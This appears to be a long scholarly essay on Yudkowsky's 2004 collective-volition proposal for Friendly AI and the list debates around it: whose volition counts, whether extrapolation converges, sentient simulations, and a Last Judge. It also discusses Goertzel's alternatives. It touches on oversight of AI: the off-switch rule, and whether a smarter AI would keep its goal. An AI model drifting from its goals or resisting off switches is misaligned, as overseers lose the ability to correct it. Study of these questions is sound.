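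Some of Yudkowsky's conclusions made Christian Rovner uncomfortable, and Rovner told him so. Yudkowsky thought this was because Rovner believed certain things are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of them, while the proposal made their wrongness depend on what a majority of extrapolated people would decide. But he argued that an AI has to learn about inalienable rights from the people who believe in them, because the rights are not "recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". He would not write them in himself because, he said, if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humankind would add a bill of rights to whatever came next, and that people would then say nobody should ever have put those rights to a vote.

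A realist can accept that human judgement is the only evidence an AI has about rights and still object to how the AI uses it. The realist wants an AI that treats people's convictions as evidence of rights that exist independently of them, and that can conclude that the majority is mistaken, just as most thermometers can be wrong about the temperature. Yudkowsky could fairly ask how the AI would know which convictions to distrust. This is the old problem of how a machine could recognise a moral truth, which the realists on the list had not solved.

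The realist also loses any moral truth about what programmers may do before the AI has produced an answer. Rovner thought of himself as a pure libertarian, and Yudkowsky conceded to him that if libertarianism is correct, it is wrong to design an initial dynamic that could coerce anyone. Yudkowsky argued in his defence that a collective process can turn itself into one that leaves every individual alone, while a process that begins with separate individuals can never become collective. He admitted that this would not excuse him if the libertarians were right. The programmers might learn from an accurate extrapolation that they should never have started it, but only after they had done so.

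## Whose volition should count

Before an AI can extrapolate anyone's volition, its programmers have to decide whose minds it will model. Yudkowsky chose the humans alive when the AI starts work, about six billion people in 2004. The programmers could instead use their own minds, or those of the wisest people they can find. They could also let each person's extrapolated volition govern only her own life, or include every being that can feel. Yudkowsky defended his choice mainly as the fair one, and his defence works better against some of these alternatives than others.

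### The programmers

Starting from the programmers has practical advantages. There are few of them, they can consent, and an AI could study each one closely. They probably agree with one another more than people in general do, so the AI would more often find enough coherence to act on. If they sincerely want everyone to have a say, an AI acting on their extrapolated volitions would give everyone a say. A later forum post, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, defends starting from a chosen group instead of all humankind.

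If only the programmers' volitions counted, outsiders would have to trust that they sincerely meant to share power. Programmers who do mean to share it lose little by including everyone from the start, and everyone else has a good reason to stop programmers who don't. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. They might also be working for someone else. Hibbard's 2003 critique predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations, not on researchers' $5,000 machines. An organisation that chose the programmers would then also be choosing whose volitions counted.

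Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers would influence the outcome whatever they did, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He pointed out that a bird chirping outside their window might influence it too. The comparison is imperfect because programmers, unlike the bird, can steer the outcome deliberately. Still, a referee who tosses a coin to decide who kicks off has also made a decision, and it is fairer than favoring one team. Yudkowsky suggested something similar for the AI's random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start off a program's random choices. He would set them by rolling thirteen dice, then auction the dice on eBay.

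### Dennis

People disagree about what is fair, often in their own favour. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world, and who therefore finds collective volition unfair. Yudkowsky addressed his answer to the person who raises Dennis as an objection, here called Alice. He would delete her name from any advice she gave him before he read it, so "give the world to Alice" would become "give the world to ____". Alice has no reason to expect that a general rule for filling the blank would pick her, so even if she is completely selfish, she should advise him to ignore anyone who claims the world.

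He added that nobody had yet protested to him on their own behalf. They always spoke for Dennis, so they did not have to defend an alternative of their own.

The political philosopher John Rawls had used a similar device, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. But deleting names removes only the crudest bias. Dennis could still favor himself by proposing that the world should go to the tallest stamp collector in Ohio, if he fits that description. The rule "Count only believers in the true faith" also contains no names, and people who propose it are usually sincere.

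Yudkowsky could also delete names only from advice that people sent him. If Dennis runs his own AI project, he does not need to persuade anyone. The argument gives other people a good reason not to support Dennis, but it gives him no reason to stop. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this, because he went on to set such projects aside.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would most likely fail in the usual way and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be no worse than filling it with smiley faces. He worried more about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, who would probably reach the same result sooner.

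He then supposed that the terrorists were good enough to solve the technical problems. They would have to be unusually cautious and quick to doubt their own reasoning, but they would still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men. They would hope that Islam would spread across the galaxies and fear spoiling this by making a mistake.

One speaker imagines an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence and asks what advice they could give him so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. Another proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and follow it. A third objects that he would never take that advice and might misread the book, so they need advice general enough to rescue a person from errors he doesn't know he is making. A fourth says that if they find such advice, they could persuade him to take it by pointing out that he would want them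 to follow it too.

Yudkowsky thought the terrorists would tell the unbeliever to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more and had grown up further, rather than trust his present self. They would still not trust the result, so they would ask him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky said he followed the advice he would give such terrorists, which he took to be the same advice they would give him.

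Each side would clearly prefer its rivals to include everyone than to include only themselves. It doesn't follow that either side would include everyone in its own machine. Suppose, with invented scores, that the terrorists value an AI that extrapolates only Muslims at 10, one that extrapolates everyone at 6, and one that extrapolates only their enemies at 0. Each side has an even chance of finishing first. The terrorists' expected scores are then:

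| | Rivals include everyone | Rivals include only their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists include everyone | 6 | 3 |
| Terrorists include only Muslims | 8 | 5 |

The 8, for example, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6. The terrorists score 6 if both sides include everyone and 5 if neither does. But they gain 2 points by including only Muslims, whatever their rivals do. If the rivals' scores are similar, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in this game. He may be right, but the terrorists are not altruists towards Americans, and neither side could easily check what the other had put in its code.

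Yudkowsky relied on self-doubt as well as bargaining. His terrorists don't know which of their beliefs are wrong, whereas the people in Rawls's thought experiment only pretend not to know who they are. Someone who fears that his own morality is badly mistaken has a reason to look beyond it, but he may look to scripture or learned clerics instead of all of humankind. In the story, the terrorist who recommends the Qur'an gives way because an unbeliever would reject it. That is a good reason not to offer the advice to an unbeliever, but not a reason for a believer to ignore it. The terrorist has to give way only if he already accepts that both sides should follow the same advice, which is what Yudkowsky needed to establish.

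The two sides also accept the procedure because they expect different results from it. Only about a quarter of the world was Muslim, so Yudkowsky's hypothetical terrorists ask for extrapolation to a medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to accept Islam. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not want them to discover "that we'll all end up as atheists", because they might be tempted to meddle. Such an agreement might not last once one side learned that it had guessed wrong.

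So the thought experiment largely assumes that rival groups would accept the same procedure. It does give a decent reason to propose including everyone, since most groups would probably like that option second best. Yudkowsky excluded projects run by Dennises and by people without moral caution, then asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over, and said he didn't know. As far as he knew, there was only one such project. He thought that two of them could agree not to care as long as neither knew.

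Hibbard thought this part of the essay ignored politics. He doubted that the Singularity Institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government to a true AI. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had received such treatment after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard also noted that the government had since largely stopped trying to suppress cryptography research, so the precedent is mixed. But if he was right about AI, the people who decided whose volition counted might never have considered what advice they would give an enemy.

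### The wisest few

Samantha Atkins objected that a few people might have a much better vision than everybody else, perhaps one that most humans would share once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that in that case extrapolation would find that vision, because the AI's task is to predict what people would decide once they were wise enough. He thought the AI could learn what "better" means, like "wiser", only from people's own judgement.

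Atkins's objection, like Christian Rovner's about coercion, appears among the questions and answers at the end of the essay. Yudkowsky chose which objections to include and wrote the final replies, so they are not a fair sample of what people on the list thought. He also announced that nobody could argue on SL4 about what collective volition would produce without donating to the institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a free pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems remained free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if". Many problems with a proposal concern what it might produce, so a critic could not always be sure whether she would be charged.

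Yudkowsky's reply to Atkins covers visionaries whom everyone else would eventually follow, but not people who are right about something that the majority would never accept, however much it learned. He was correct that somebody has to judge what is best, but this doesn't mean that everybody's judgement should have the same weight, just as patients don't choose surgeons by vote.

The difficulty with favoring the wise is choosing them. Yudkowsky agreed that people widely regard some individuals as wiser and kinder than others, but he thought it unwise to let people nominate themselves. He considered it "taking over the world by proxy" for the programmers to write the criteria, and noted that al-Qaeda programmers would have their own list of wise men. He would have allowed a majority of extrapolated volitions to give the wise more weight, but he strongly disliked the idea because it smacked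 of disenfranchisement.

He asked what would happen if even the best people were not good enough. In that case the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone. His own theory suggests a reason to extrapolate only the best people. The more the AI has to change a person, the less anyone should trust the result, and kind, thoughtful people presumably need less changing. A group of them might therefore give a more reliable answer. That advantage would disappear if the selectors chose badly, though, and people looking for the wise strongly tend to choose people who agree with them.

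### If most people are not nice

Including everyone alive avoids this selection. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to count every human being, but to count what they would decide after extrapolation rather than how they would vote now. In May 2003, during his quarrel with Hibbard, he had told the list that "There is no divine right of democracy". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

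People might still be bad and stay bad. Yudkowsky asked anyone who thought so what they were comparing people with. If they could picture something nicer, a human brain had produced that picture, and extrapolation was his way of finding it. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks all humans are rotten, but it doesn't help if the picture appeals to only a few people.

He took that case seriously, and imagined that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, and that the other 80% are what he called "bastards". The 80% would not vote for anything that harmed themselves. But they might agree to a rule that anyone can do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the six billion voters except the few who care about fairness, so it would pass. The 80% might also rewrite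 the process to leave out the 20%, or make sure the 20% grew up to be selfish too.

Exclusion could then repeat itself. If 80% of those who remained excluded a further 20% each time, the process would represent 64% of humankind after the second round, about 51% after the third and 41% after the fourth. By that point a minority would govern, although a large majority of those still included had approved every step. (The essay considers only one round.)

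Yudkowsky called the 80% case "a real possibility" but would not design the system to prevent it. He argued that a safeguard would add complexity and another chance of error, and might block something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He allowed the programmers to shut the system off but not to steer it. If they did shut it off, he thought they might try again with an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or with an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people from the nicest 99%. He therefore preferred to include everyone but did not treat this as inviolable. The 99% option would require somebody to decide who was included, which is the kind of decision he had argued programmers should not make.

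### Rovner's objection and the one-way hatch

The 80% case was one of the conclusions that made Rovner uncomfortable. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share that idea. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

Under the arrangement Rovner had in mind, each person's extrapolated volition would govern her own affairs and nobody else's. Its attraction is that no majority could outvote anyone about her own life. Yudkowsky considered it acceptable as an end point but not as a starting point, because a collective process could change into an individual one but not the reverse, which he called a "one-way hatch". He said that if the hatch opened in the other direction, he would recommend starting with individuals.

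His reason was that separate volitions need rules for how they interact. Somebody has to define what counts as an individual, what belongs to whom and what counts as interference. Suppose the programmers decide that noise is not interference, and a century later nearly everyone wants to change that rule. In a purely individual system, no one has the authority to change it for everybody, so one person who likes noise can block the change forever. If the system starts with a collective volition, the extrapolated population could correct the rule, or could decide to leave every individual alone from then on.

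Rovner said that he didn't impose his libertarianism on others. Yudkowsky urged him to go further and not impose it on humankind, meaning that programmers should not choose libertarianism on everyone's behalf. Rovner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

He had good reason to. A collective process can turn into an individual one, but only if the extrapolated majority wants it to, and the libertarian fears a majority that doesn't. The 80% in Yudkowsky's example would have no motive to let the 20% go. A collective process can also take irreversible steps. Once it excludes the 20%, they can't vote themselves back in. Yudkowsky thought that the bill of rights he expected from humankind might bind all later systems forever, whatever people came to think of it.

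The image of a hatch also understates what individuals can do. They can join clubs, firms and republics and agree to obey them, though they can't make others join. The programmers could even allow the rules to change if, say, 99% of people agreed, so that one lover of noise could not block everybody. Yudkowsky would presumably object that the 99% is another guess by the programmers, and a hard one to remove. But his own process also needs a threshold for agreement, so the two designs differ less than he implied. The asymmetry is a good argument against individual rules that nobody can ever amend, but a weaker one against strong initial protections for individuals that people could change with difficulty.

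Yudkowsky had once been a stricter libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. He thought that much of human nature, and not only the bad part, would disappear if people could never affect one another without permission. The majority might want everyone to pay at least some attention to where humankind was going, instead of "holing up in a cave forever". He accepted that he might later find himself in a 5% minority whose philosophies worked out to pure libertarianism, having thrown away his one chance to free humanity, but he thought that would still be better than being dead.

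### Separate domains

Other list members looked for something between a single collective and separate individuals. Judging by Russell Wallace's exchange with Michael Wilson in November 2005, his Domain Protection scheme would have people live in separate domains that could follow different paths. By then Wallace thought his scheme and Yudkowsky's might be closer than they looked. As Wilson's reply quotes him, he agreed that an AI has to interpret people's volitions with some intelligence, so that it doesn't kill them by granting a foolish wish. His "real stumbling block" was the collective part. He would have had far fewer problems with it if people had a right to refuse the others' path and take their own.

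Wilson replied that this sounded like Domain Protection with everyone starting in the same domain. He classed Wallace's scheme with attempts to build in an objective morality, because both set permanent rules, and he doubted that any human could think such rules through well enough. He said that collective volition would in theory add an escape clause if one was a good idea, but that in practice the outcome would depend on the starting conditions and structure of the process far more than Yudkowsky might like.

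That concession helps Wallace, because if the starting conditions partly determine whether people ever get a right to leave, omitting the right is not neutral. Wilson was willing to adjust the structure of the process to make some conclusions easier to reach, and he preferred this to writing rules. Such adjustments could give the programmers as much influence as a rule would, and would be harder for outsiders to notice. Wallace thought Yudkowsky was afraid to let people start adding preconditions. He answered that even if a hundred would be bad, the right number might not be zero, and Wilson agreed.

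Goertzel had considered dividing the universe among different outlooks that August. He supposed that minds of superhuman intelligence tend to settle into one of a few final outlooks, and that which one a given human reaches depends partly on her environment. If three outlooks result in 45%, 35% and 20% of cases (the figures are invented), an AI that imposes the most common one goes against the result in 55% of cases. Goertzel was not at all comfortable with that. He thought of giving each outlook a share of the universe in proportion to its probability, so that the least common would get a fifth. But he saw that people might not want such a division whichever outlook they reached, or that the only ones in favour might be those who shared the outlook of whoever imposed it.

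Separate territories would protect the 20% from the 80% better than collective volition would, but they would not help the victims of the computing-power rule. Sentient beings whom someone creates and tortures live in the torturer's own domain, and a right to leave would not help them if he controlled the exits. A child born into a cruel domain is in a similar position, at least until she is old enough to know that other domains exist. Some rules would therefore have to apply inside every domain, and the programmers would again have to decide whose judgement those rules should follow.

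### Infants, animals and future minds

Yudkowsky used infants to argue against starting with individuals. He doubted that the AI would find a wish to become an adult anywhere in a six-month-old's mind, although her parents want this for her and her genes normally bring it about. If the AI consulted only her mind and gave her more knowledge and intelligence, she might grow into an enormously capable mind that never became recognisably human. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease pose a related problem, because their volitions might not include what others would call rescue.

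A collective process would let other people's wishes for a child count. Yudkowsky suggested that humankind might define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to become eighteen before deciding where to go next. He also imagined that the civilisation of the thirty-second century might disagree and let infants develop however they liked. That seemed to him like "following philosophy off a cliff", but he thought the majority could correct him if he was wrong.

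The ordinary libertarian answer is that parents act as guardians until a child can decide for herself. This would work reasonably well for most infants, but it is harder to apply to a man with dementia who once left instructions to let him die and now seems to enjoy life. Someone has to decide which of his wishes the guardian should follow. The programmers of an individual system would have to make that decision in advance, so Yudkowsky was right that such a system contains moral decisions its supporters may overlook.

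Yudkowsky wanted to begin with only the billions of humans then alive and let their extrapolated majority choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Many people care about animals, and more might if they knew what life in a cage is like, so this could turn out well for the chimpanzees, but it would depend entirely on what humans came to want. If programmers in 1800 had extrapolated only slave-owners, the slave-owners might eventually have chosen to include the slaves, but the process would still have been unfair to the slaves.

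The arguments about Dennis and al-Qaeda don't justify leaving animals out. Alice is not allowed to write her own name in her advice, but she can still write "humans", which favours her almost as reliably. The terrorists are included because they too could build a machine and give advice about it, whereas a chimpanzee can do neither. If fairness means following a rule that one would accept from the other side's position, it is hard to see why the other side must be able to talk.

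There are better reasons for hesitating to include all sentient beings. An AI can work out what Fred would want if he knew more, but a hen that knew enough to have a view about an AI's code would have little in common with an actual hen. There are also several times as many chickens as people, so with equal votes humans would be a small minority. And the programmers would have to decide on the first attempt which creatures are sentient. Yudkowsky could add that people can extend membership later, while it would be very hard to withdraw it from billions of new voters. This is the one-way hatch argument again, with the same weakness that people would not have to let the animals in.

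Animals might fit better into a scheme that measures welfare, since a hen can suffer without holding any opinions. Hibbard wanted to combine the happiness of all humans by some formula, which could be extended to hens much more easily than an extrapolation of volitions could. On the list, Goertzel also sketched a version of his repeated extrapolation in which AIs took part along with humans. If such minds could copy themselves, someone would also have to decide whether each copy got its own vote.

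Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the trillions or more people who might live one day, but he thought that at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to the six billion already alive. One good reason not to give future people votes is that the AI's choice would determine who they are. If one plan led to a trillion contented farmers and another to a trillion contented uploads, each population would presumably vote for the plan that created it, and the AI could decide the result by predicting more voters for one side. So the living would have to decide on behalf of everyone who might exist later, including the sentient beings whom the 80% would allow anyone to create and torture.

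## Whether extrapolation would give one answer, and whether to trust it

Collective volition gives an AI something to do only where people's extrapolated volitions agree. People often asked Yudkowsky how the initial dynamic would force the volitions to agree, and he answered that it wouldn't. The AI would do its best to find out what humanity wants. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the programmers would have to accept that, because an AI that computed something else instead would no longer be doing what they built it for.

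He did expect some agreement. He wrote that the mutual hatreds of Israelis and Palestinians, and of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, but that the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. He had made much the same argument about selfishness and altruism in 2001.

Suppose a population of 100 consists of two hostile groups of 45 and ten people who wish everybody well. If they vote on helping one group, its members vote for, its enemies vote against, and the ten carry the proposal by 55 to 45. A proposal to help the other group passes the same way. But if the groups number 70 and 20, a proposal to help the smaller one fails by 70 to 30. The hostile votes cancel out only when the two groups are about the same size, and persecuted minorities are usually much smaller than the majorities.

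Attitudes add up only when people direct them at the same thing, and this can be as true of hatred as of love. Most parents love their own children best, so those preferences largely cancel out. But if nearly everybody despised the same small sect, their contempt would add up.

Yudkowsky counted on extrapolation to remove much of this disagreement. He thought people often disagree because they guess differently about facts or reason badly. They may also act on impulses they wish were weaker, or on desires they would not want the AI to count. If the sect's neighbours hate it because they think it poisons wells, learning that it does not should help. But suppose a woman would let five strangers die to save her daughter, and a man thinks this is wrong. If they agree on the facts and neither is ashamed of their view, it is less clear what would settle their dispute.

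Hibbard had a different reason to doubt that the volitions would converge. A prediction of the future is a range of possible futures with probabilities attached, and he thought there might be no single collective volition that applied across the range. Since the laws of physics are not settled, he found it hard to imagine a prediction that did converge, however powerful the AI. This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal than it would be against an AI that had to plan all of history, because he wanted the AI to leave options open where the futures diverge, and he guessed that people would want only emergency first aid from it. Some predictions, such as that people will not want to become paperclips, don't require settled physics.

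So there might be real agreement about very little. For example, nearly everyone might want humankind to survive but agree on little else. Even then, an AI that acted on this wish might have to monitor every computer on Earth to stop people from building dangerous machines, and people could share the wish and still disagree about how much monitoring to accept.

### If there is no agreement

If people's volitions did not cohere at first, Yudkowsky thought it permissible, though dangerous, for the AI to try more than one plausible definition of "want". It would try only a few definitions, look only for coherence, and accept a result that was coherent enough. In his example, the AI extrapolates until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and do not conflict with any long-distance vetoes. If that fails, it tries the steps in a different order, and if that also fails, it gives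 up because humankind apparently doesn't want anything.

Even this small search covers many possible answers, because the AI can extrapolate by any amount. Suppose people would agree on one future after 20 years of imagined growth, disagree after 40, and agree on a very different future after 60. A rule that stops at the first agreement picks the 20-year future, though people might well be wiser after 60 years. Yudkowsky wanted a person to check that the answer made sense, but both of these futures might pass that check.

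A single person may not have one correct extrapolation either. In a forum thread that includes a comment by Ricky Loynd, one participant mentions the "time cube guy", whose website claimed that four days pass simultaneously in each rotation of the Earth. The participant thought that little would be left of this man without his delusions, and that his values were too tangled up with them to be separated in a principled way. Another participant warned against using common sense to predict the output of a process that nobody yet has the concepts to specify. That warning is fair, but it also applies to predictions that the process would work.

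Wei Dai later raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's account of morality, in which "right" means roughly what a person's moral thinking would arrive at if they heard all the arguments. On this account, "right" refers to nothing if that thinking arrives at nothing coherent. Dai thought the word should still mean something in that case, though he allowed that better definitions of extrapolation or coherence might save the general approach.

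Suppose that Fred would become either a strict pacifist or a defender of just wars, depending on the order in which he heard the arguments. It would be odd to conclude that he means nothing when he says that torturing a child for fun is wrong. Yudkowsky could reply that both Freds condemn the torture, so "right" has a meaning wherever the possible Freds agree. This is a good answer if Fred's morality is only partly incoherent, but it doesn't help if the possible Freds have nothing in common. A moral realist would say that the torture is wrong even then. An AI that finds no coherent volition can shut down, as Yudkowsky wanted, but people who learn that their morality is incoherent still have to decide how to act.

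### Predicting people without creating them

Even if people's volitions cohere, the AI has to model people to find out what those volitions are, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Suppose the AI follows six billion people through fifty years in each of a thousand possible futures. That is 300 trillion years of simulated life, and in some of those futures people go mad or burn witches. If the simulated people can feel, the AI might cause more suffering before it helps anyone than there has been in all of human history.

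Yudkowsky replied that he could imagine people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his head, and that quantum randomness would prevent a perfect simulation anyway. He also thought that the AI might predict a population much more reliably than it could predict any individual. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with something. Such predictions might be enough for the AI to write its own successor. He suggested that very crude models, based on little information, might also predict some things correctly.

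Pollsters rely on the same effect. If the AI gave each of six billion people an 80% chance of agreeing, and its errors about different people were independent, the true share would almost certainly be within 0.002 percentage points of 80%. So if the AI is uncertain by two points either way, nearly all of that uncertainty must come from possible errors that skew its predictions about many people in the same direction. Studying more people does not reduce these errors. Pollsters can detect them by comparing their polls with election results, but there is no such check on a prediction of how people would vote after another fifty years of thinking.

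Yudkowsky worried that the ban on sentient simulations could cause such errors. It might bias the AI's predictions or prevent the extrapolation from starting. For example, people might change their minds about prisons mainly by feeling some of what prisoners feel, and a model that feels nothing might fail to predict this change in everybody. He thought the ban might also interfere with predicting which simulations people would decide to count as sentient. He told readers to ask him again in a year.

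In November 2005, Wilson described the proposal as leaving nearly everything to the AI's analysis of people, but keeping a couple of basic rules. One was to avoid, or try to avoid, creating sentient beings during the extrapolation. To apply that rule, the AI needs a way to tell which simulations would be sentient, and the programmers have to supply it before the AI can consult anybody. If they get it wrong, extrapolated humankind could correct the mistake only after the AI had done the harm.

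### The Last Judge

An AI could predict people accurately and still produce something terrible, because people might want it or the programmers might have defined "want" badly. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge would look only once and answer only yes or no.

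He had doubts about letting anyone look at the future that extrapolation would produce. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800. Some would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to give up slavery. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He thought any future, however good, was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today. A judge who rejected whatever horrified her would therefore reject good futures along with bad ones.

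She could also approve a bad one. Yudkowsky returned to his worry about infants who grow into enormously capable minds that never become human. The judge might see their grieving parents, read wise-sounding moral arguments for letting this happen, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. He said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

She also could not detect every problem, because she could not watch a billion years of history and would have to rely on the AI's description of it. She might notice if the AI had correctly predicted that people would want something monstrous, but if the prediction was wrong, the description would probably contain the same mistakes as the plan.

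Yudkowsky left it to a future theory of Friendly AI to determine whether the project needed a human Last Judge. His general rule was not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. He thought the programmers should not start the AI until it was much better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. When Rovner worried about coercion, Yudkowsky told him that either the Last Judge would have to say yes first or the AI would have to pass whatever check the theory required.

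The judge would give only a yes or a no because anything more would let her choose the future herself. The programmers were under the same restriction: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they stopped the AI, Yudkowsky would let them try again with a different starting point, up to three tries in total. He counted this as about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A choice among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. (Strictly, they could also reject all three results, which makes four options, or 2 bits.) Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits, and he thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to use that many.

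If the programmers secretly want a certain outcome, each extra try makes them more likely to get it. If each new design has a 10% chance of producing that outcome, they have a 27% chance of getting it in three tries (1 − 0.9³) and an 81% chance in sixteen. Extra tries also make honest mistakes more likely. If a judge wrongly approves one bad future in ten, and all three designs lead to bad futures, there is a 27% chance that she will approve at least one.

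However, counting tries leaves out the programmers' influence over which designs to try. If they could guess what each of a thousand designs would produce, they could pick the one they liked and need only one try. Yudkowsky would have called this gerrymandering, but outsiders might not be able to detect it.

### Goertzel's iterated version

Goertzel thought a yes-or-no answer was too crude. In August 2005, after considering whether a Last Judge might divide the universe among different outlooks, he wrote that he would not accept an extrapolator's results as good merely because a Last Judge had approved them.

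His iterated version gave living people a larger role. They would study each extrapolator's results before the next one predicted their volition, and this would repeat until the answers roughly agreed for a few rounds.

Suppose the first machine predicts that people would choose to live for a thousand years. They discuss this for a decade, and many decide that the machine underestimated how tired of themselves they would get. The second machine, which starts from these better-informed people, predicts 200 years, the third 220 and the fourth 215. People might then reasonably trust an answer near 215. But if the builders had misunderstood how people's morals develop, they would probably have made the same mistake in every machine, and the answers could converge and still be wrong.

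Goertzel noted that this procedure covers only futures in which people build a series of extrapolators and study the results, which may be a small share of all possible futures. He also suggested that people could give a superhuman AI the short-term goal of becoming intelligent enough to build the first extrapolator. He liked this goal because it was concrete and could be achieved quickly. But he asked how anyone could know that the AI would still pursue this goal once it was smarter than people.

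He did not claim to have solved the problem of Friendly AI. He suspected that by the time anyone could build an extrapolator, humankind would have either handed power over the universe to its creations or realised that it had never had that power.

### Aggregation without extrapolation

Five years later, Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, dropped extrapolation. He retold the story of Fred and Steve, replacing the murder with a marriage. Fred says he has decided to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that he believes sex appeal is never a good reason to marry. Without his unconscious attraction to his mother, he would be disgusted that he had ever wanted to marry Susie. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition does not include marrying her.

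Goertzel wrote that he would be extremely wary of any being that extrapolated his volition like this and tried to impose it on him. He preferred to use "volition" roughly in its ordinary sense, for what a person chooses. In that sense, Fred's volition in his story is to kill Steve and marry Susie. The story is persuasive because most readers side with the AI about the murder and with Fred about the marriage. But the marriage, unlike the murder, is a private matter between two willing people, so an AI could predict that Fred would regret it and still leave him alone. Yudkowsky had suggested that the AI should not manage the details of people's lives.

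Goertzel's method starts from what people want and believe now. He called a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs", and considered the two together because a goal's meaning often depends on the person's beliefs. A computer would look for a set that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets that people actually hold, and the evidence for its beliefs. Including a popular superstition would make a set score higher on similarity but lower on evidence.

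Somebody would still have to make many choices, including how to weight the criteria and how to calculate the average. Suppose, with invented scores, that one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to two people's views and 0.1 to a third's, while another has 0.6 to all three. The first candidate has the higher ordinary average, 0.63 to 0.6. Averaging the square roots and then squaring the result gives low scores more weight, and puts the second candidate ahead, 0.6 to 0.54. The choice of average can therefore decide whether two people override a third. Goertzel considered this flexibility an advantage, and strongly suspected that collective volition would be flexible in the same way if anyone specified it as precisely. That suspicion was probably right, since Yudkowsky had given no formula for coherence.

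He also had practical reasons to avoid extrapolation. In experiments with a reasoning program, he had found that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes led to very different beliefs, even when there was a consistent set close to the original. He thought extrapolation might go wrong in a similar way. His own method searches directly for a consistent set close to what people already think, and he believed researchers could already try it on simple software agents.

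Goertzel also thought that part of being Fred was finding out for himself that he didn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out for him and arranges his world accordingly, Fred loses that part of his life. Goertzel wanted an AI that would summarise humanity as it is and change as people changed.

Such an AI would start with people's cruelty as well as their kindness, and Goertzel accepted that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would. He considered counting only the views people hold in a reflective frame of mind. That would exclude what they want in a rage, but calm people have defended slavery. An AI that aggregated the views of 1800 might have begun by protecting slavery and made it much harder to abolish.

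Goertzel's method will also always produce some best available compromise, even if people disagree so deeply that hardly anyone likes it. Yudkowsky thought it a serious mistake to force a confident answer from a procedure that had turned out to be inadequate. To avoid that mistake, Goertzel's method would need an extra rule for when to produce no answer.

### Help from outside humanity

Samantha Atkins objected that even an AI that saved humankind would be an alien "gift", and asked why humanity should not improve itself. Yudkowsky offered her his "breathing space" and also told her to assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors. Because they were human and intended to fix things, he thought humanity would still, in an abstract sense, be helping itself.

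This is an answer about who would deserve the credit, but Atkins was also asking who would do the work. If a foreign charity builds a dam above a village, human beings have solved the village's water problem, but the villagers haven't, and they will need the charity's engineers when the dam leaks. Her alternative has a problem too, because people would improve at different speeds, and the first to become much more intelligent could impose their wishes on everyone else. Wilson mentioned another option, an AI that takes specific actions to reduce the risk of extinction and then shuts down. That would leave people more to do for themselves, though the programmers would have to decide which actions it should take.

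Philip Sutton asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the collective volition. Yudkowsky answered that it would be silly, and even harmful, for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, because they would be inventing arguments against a good answer they would otherwise have reached. But he also listed reasons why he might disagree with humanity's extrapolated volition. The extrapolation might be wrong, his own extrapolated volition might differ from the majority's, or he might be ornery enough to find fault with anything. He wrote that he needed to make his own decisions so that someday he could grow up and vote.

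A dissenter would have trouble telling which of these explanations applied to her, especially since Yudkowsky did not want the AI to display its reasoning. If the extrapolation is wrong, she may be one of the few people who noticed, and the AI ought to take her protest as evidence. Yudkowsky wrote, "If we scream, the rules change", but did not say how many people would have to scream or how the AI would distinguish a warning from ordinary discontent.

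### Rival projects and failed computation

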